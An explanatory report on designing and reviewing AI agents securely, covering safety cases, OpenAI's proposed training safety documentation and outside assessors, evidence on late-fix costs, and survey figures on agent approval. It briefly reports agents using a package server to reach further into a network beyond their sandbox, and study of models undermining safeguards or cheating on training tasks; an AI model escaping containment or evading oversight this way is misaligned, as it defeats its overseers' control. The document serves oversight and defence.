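The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of businesses. It requires makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to assess security risks and take them into account from planning through to maintenance. The EU adopted it in 2024, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. The shop might come under the Act if it sold its agent to other businesses, but probably not if it only used the agent itself. The AI Act also has security requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but a refund agent is unlikely to count as one.

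### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the method is already common in aviation and nuclear power. Unlike a threat model, which lists what could go wrong, a safety case starts with a claim about safety that then has to be justified.

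The shop might claim that its agent can't give away more than £200 a day. This depends on three further claims:

- Only the refund tool can give away anything of value.
- The refund tool counts every refund and stops at £200.
- The agent can't change the limit or reset the count.

The shop could support the first claim with a list of the agent's tools and permissions, the second with the 500-refund test, and the third with a check of who can write to the tool's files. If the shop later added vouchers, the first claim would be false and the argument would fail, even though the refund tool still worked.

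In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but concedes that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aircraft or nuclear plants, because models behave in new and complex ways as they become more capable.

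The proposed documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and attack every service a model could access during training. That last step would have covered the package server that OpenAI's agents used to reach the internet.

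According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI also proposed that someone other than the author of a safety case look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

The automatic pause wouldn't have helped with the alert of 27 June, even if it had covered evaluations, because staff responded to that alert and decided that the evaluation could continue. Another proposed rule might have helped more. It requires the company to begin a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs if a newly discovered problem could invalidate a safety case. Agents using the package server to get further into the network would surely have invalidated a claim that the sandbox contained them. A written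 claim gives on-call staff something definite to check, so they don't have to judge under pressure how serious an alert is.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. But in November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) said that a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave.

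The leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, which wants to release its models, so outside review matters. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to undermine their safeguards and whether OpenAI could detect such behaviour from a model's reasoning.

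OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for a rethink of the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. A neat argument can still rest on weak evidence. The shop can easily check the claim that only the refund tool can give away anything of value, because it controls the list of tools. A claim that a model has no hidden tendency to cheat is much harder to check.

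### Whether late fixes cost more

A common reason to review a design early is that changes become more expensive later. The UK National Cyber Security Centre says that investing in secure design "will prevent costly redesigns later". It gives no figures, but most software engineers would probably agree. Changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions.

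*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation it found for the belief that delayed issues are harder to resolve to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) or his related work. Boehm's data came from large projects in the 1970s at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. The paper found only nine sources of supporting evidence from real projects, and the original data was often no longer available.

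The reported increases also varied widely. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM said that on large projects, fixing a defect after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing it early. But at a NASA centre, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it, an increase of only 25%.

Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. For each issue, they looked at the phase that introduced it, the phase that resolved it and the time the fix took. Issues that had waited longer did not take consistently or substantially more effort to resolve. They suggest that delay may have made issues harder to fix when programmers used punch cards, and may still do so in some projects, but that modern tools make it much easier to change existing code.

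The result is important because it contradicts what many people treat as a law, but the evidence is limited to 171 teams that all used the Team Software Process, a method developed by the employer of two of the paper's authors. Menzies and colleagues argue that this method mainly helps teams record their work and couldn't have eliminated such a large effect. That may be right, but teams that carefully record every issue are probably better organised than average, and good organisation could keep late fixes easy.

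Their definition of the effect is also demanding. For late fixes to count as "very much" harder, the effort mⱼ in a phase has to exceed the total for all earlier phases:

mⱼ > m₁ + m₂ + … + mⱼ₋₁

Suppose a fix takes 1 hour during requirements, 1.5 hours during design and 2 hours during coding. The effort has doubled, but this increase wouldn't meet the study's threshold because 2 is less than 1 + 1.5. Menzies and colleagues also report that most of their comparisons showed no statistically significant increase at all. Even so, the study is stronger evidence against a hundredfold increase than against a moderate one.

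### What this means for agents

Menzies and colleagues studied ordinary software and counted issues of every kind, most of which probably had little to do with architecture. One older project they describe, a missile defence system with a million lines of code, is more relevant. Changes to its design, including its architecture, took about twice as much effort as changes to the code or tests, and the effort needed for fixes rose only slowly as the project went on. Boehm attributed this slow rise to a development process that dealt with architectural risks early. This supports early design review, but the evidence comes from a single project whose data isn't available.

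Some fixes to an agent, such as removing a tool, should be easy at any stage, and coding agents can now make many larger changes quickly. But replacing a shared credential may depend on the company that runs the shop's payment service, and better programming tools can't make that company act faster.

The effort of fixing a security flaw may also be a small part of its total cost. Suppose a flaw in the refund tool takes ten hours to fix, at £50 an hour, no matter when someone finds it. If reviewers find it in the design, it costs the shop £500. If someone finds it 60 days after release, and a fraudster has taken £200 on each of those days, the shop has also lost £12,000. And if the flaw has leaked customers' addresses, fixing it can't make them private again. Menzies and colleagues measured only the effort of the fix, so early review could be well worth the effort even if late fixes were never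 harder to make.

A detailed review at the start of a project can be premature, though, because the builders may not yet know which tools the agent will need or which model it will use. Reviewers could spend days on features that nobody ends up building, and people may rely on their conclusions after the design has changed. For the shop, the best compromise is probably to settle credentials, memory and the handling of money before writing much code, and to review individual tools as it adds them.

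An early review is useful only if reviewers can recognise the flaws that matter, and some evidence suggests they can. NVIDIA's testers kept finding the same four failures in agents they could exploit, and a reviewer could notice all four in an accurate diagram of the system. Design reviewers wouldn't have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server, but they could have asked what would happen if the server had one.

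### Where the 14.4% figure comes from

According to a widely repeated statistic, only 14.4% of AI agents go live with full security and IT approval. The figure comes from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Shadow AI Watch dates the report to 4 February 2026.

People who repeat the figure disagree about what it measures. Dumbris (2026), in *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval*, treats it as a share of agents. Infonaligy's *Only 14% of AI Agent Deployments Have Full Security Approval* treats it as the share of technical teams with approval for all their agents. These shares can differ greatly. If nine teams each have one approved agent and a tenth has 91 unapproved ones, 90% of the teams have full approval but only 9% of the agents do.

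Two accounts of the survey also leave it unclear which group of respondents produced the 14.4%. Claw Times says Gravitee surveyed 919 executives and practitioners. Shadow AI Watch says the executives' answers came from a December 2025 survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents in the US and UK.

If 919 randomly chosen people had answered the question, the margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough for most purposes. But that margin accounts only for chance differences in who was sampled, not for respondents who guess or interpret "full approval" differently. Many may have had to guess, since DIGIT reports from the same study that organisations monitor or secure an average of only 47% of their agents.

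The figure can also sound worse as people retell it. According to Shadow AI Watch, 80.9% of technical teams had moved beyond planning into testing or production, but Infonaligy retells this as 81% having agents in production. A team that is still testing may not have reached its release decision, so some missing approvals might be normal. The figure also doesn't mean that the other 85.6% had no review, because that group includes agents with partial approval.

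Gravitee's commercial interest is another reason for caution, since companies that worry about unapproved agents are its potential customers. The survey makes it plausible that many organisations deploy agents without full approval, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

### What companies say they do

Other surveys cover particular controls, and their results are easier to interpret than those on general approval. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents. The most common reported arrangement is therefore close to what the government guidance recommends, though actual practice may differ.

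Only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks an agent's action when it exceeds the agent's limits. Another 38% said the action requires a person's approval, and 24% said it must be logged. A log entry may help investigators later, but it won't stop the action. Even if every approval rule works, only about half of these organisations would stop the agent before it acts.

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of security chiefs, found that 21% of organisations use shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions to manage agents' access. Decisions about credentials seem to be among the hardest to reverse, so these organisations may face more work later. Okta sells identity software and benefits if companies worry about this. But security chiefs have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own organisation, and some may not know about every shared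 account, so the true share could be higher.

Self-reported controls don't show whether review prevents harm. According to Gravitee's press release, carried by CIO Dive (2026), 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year. This figure and the 14.4% don't show that missing approvals caused the incidents, because the two totals are compatible with any relationship between approval and incidents.

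If both figures counted companies, then out of 1,000 companies, 144 would have full approval and 120 would have had no incident. All 120 could be among the 144 with full approval, in which case 83% of approved companies avoided incidents and none of the others did. Or all 120 could be among the 856 without full approval, in which case every approved company had an incident.

A survey could do better by reporting incidents separately for approved and unapproved agents. Even then, companies with careful reviewers probably also have better logs, so they might notice and report more incidents. An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could ask 40 teams to build the same customer-service agent, give 20 randomly chosen teams a design review in the first week, and have the same adaptive attackers test all 40 agents. They could then compare how much money and data the attackers took, how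 many legitimate tasks each agent completed, and how many hours each team spent on fixes.
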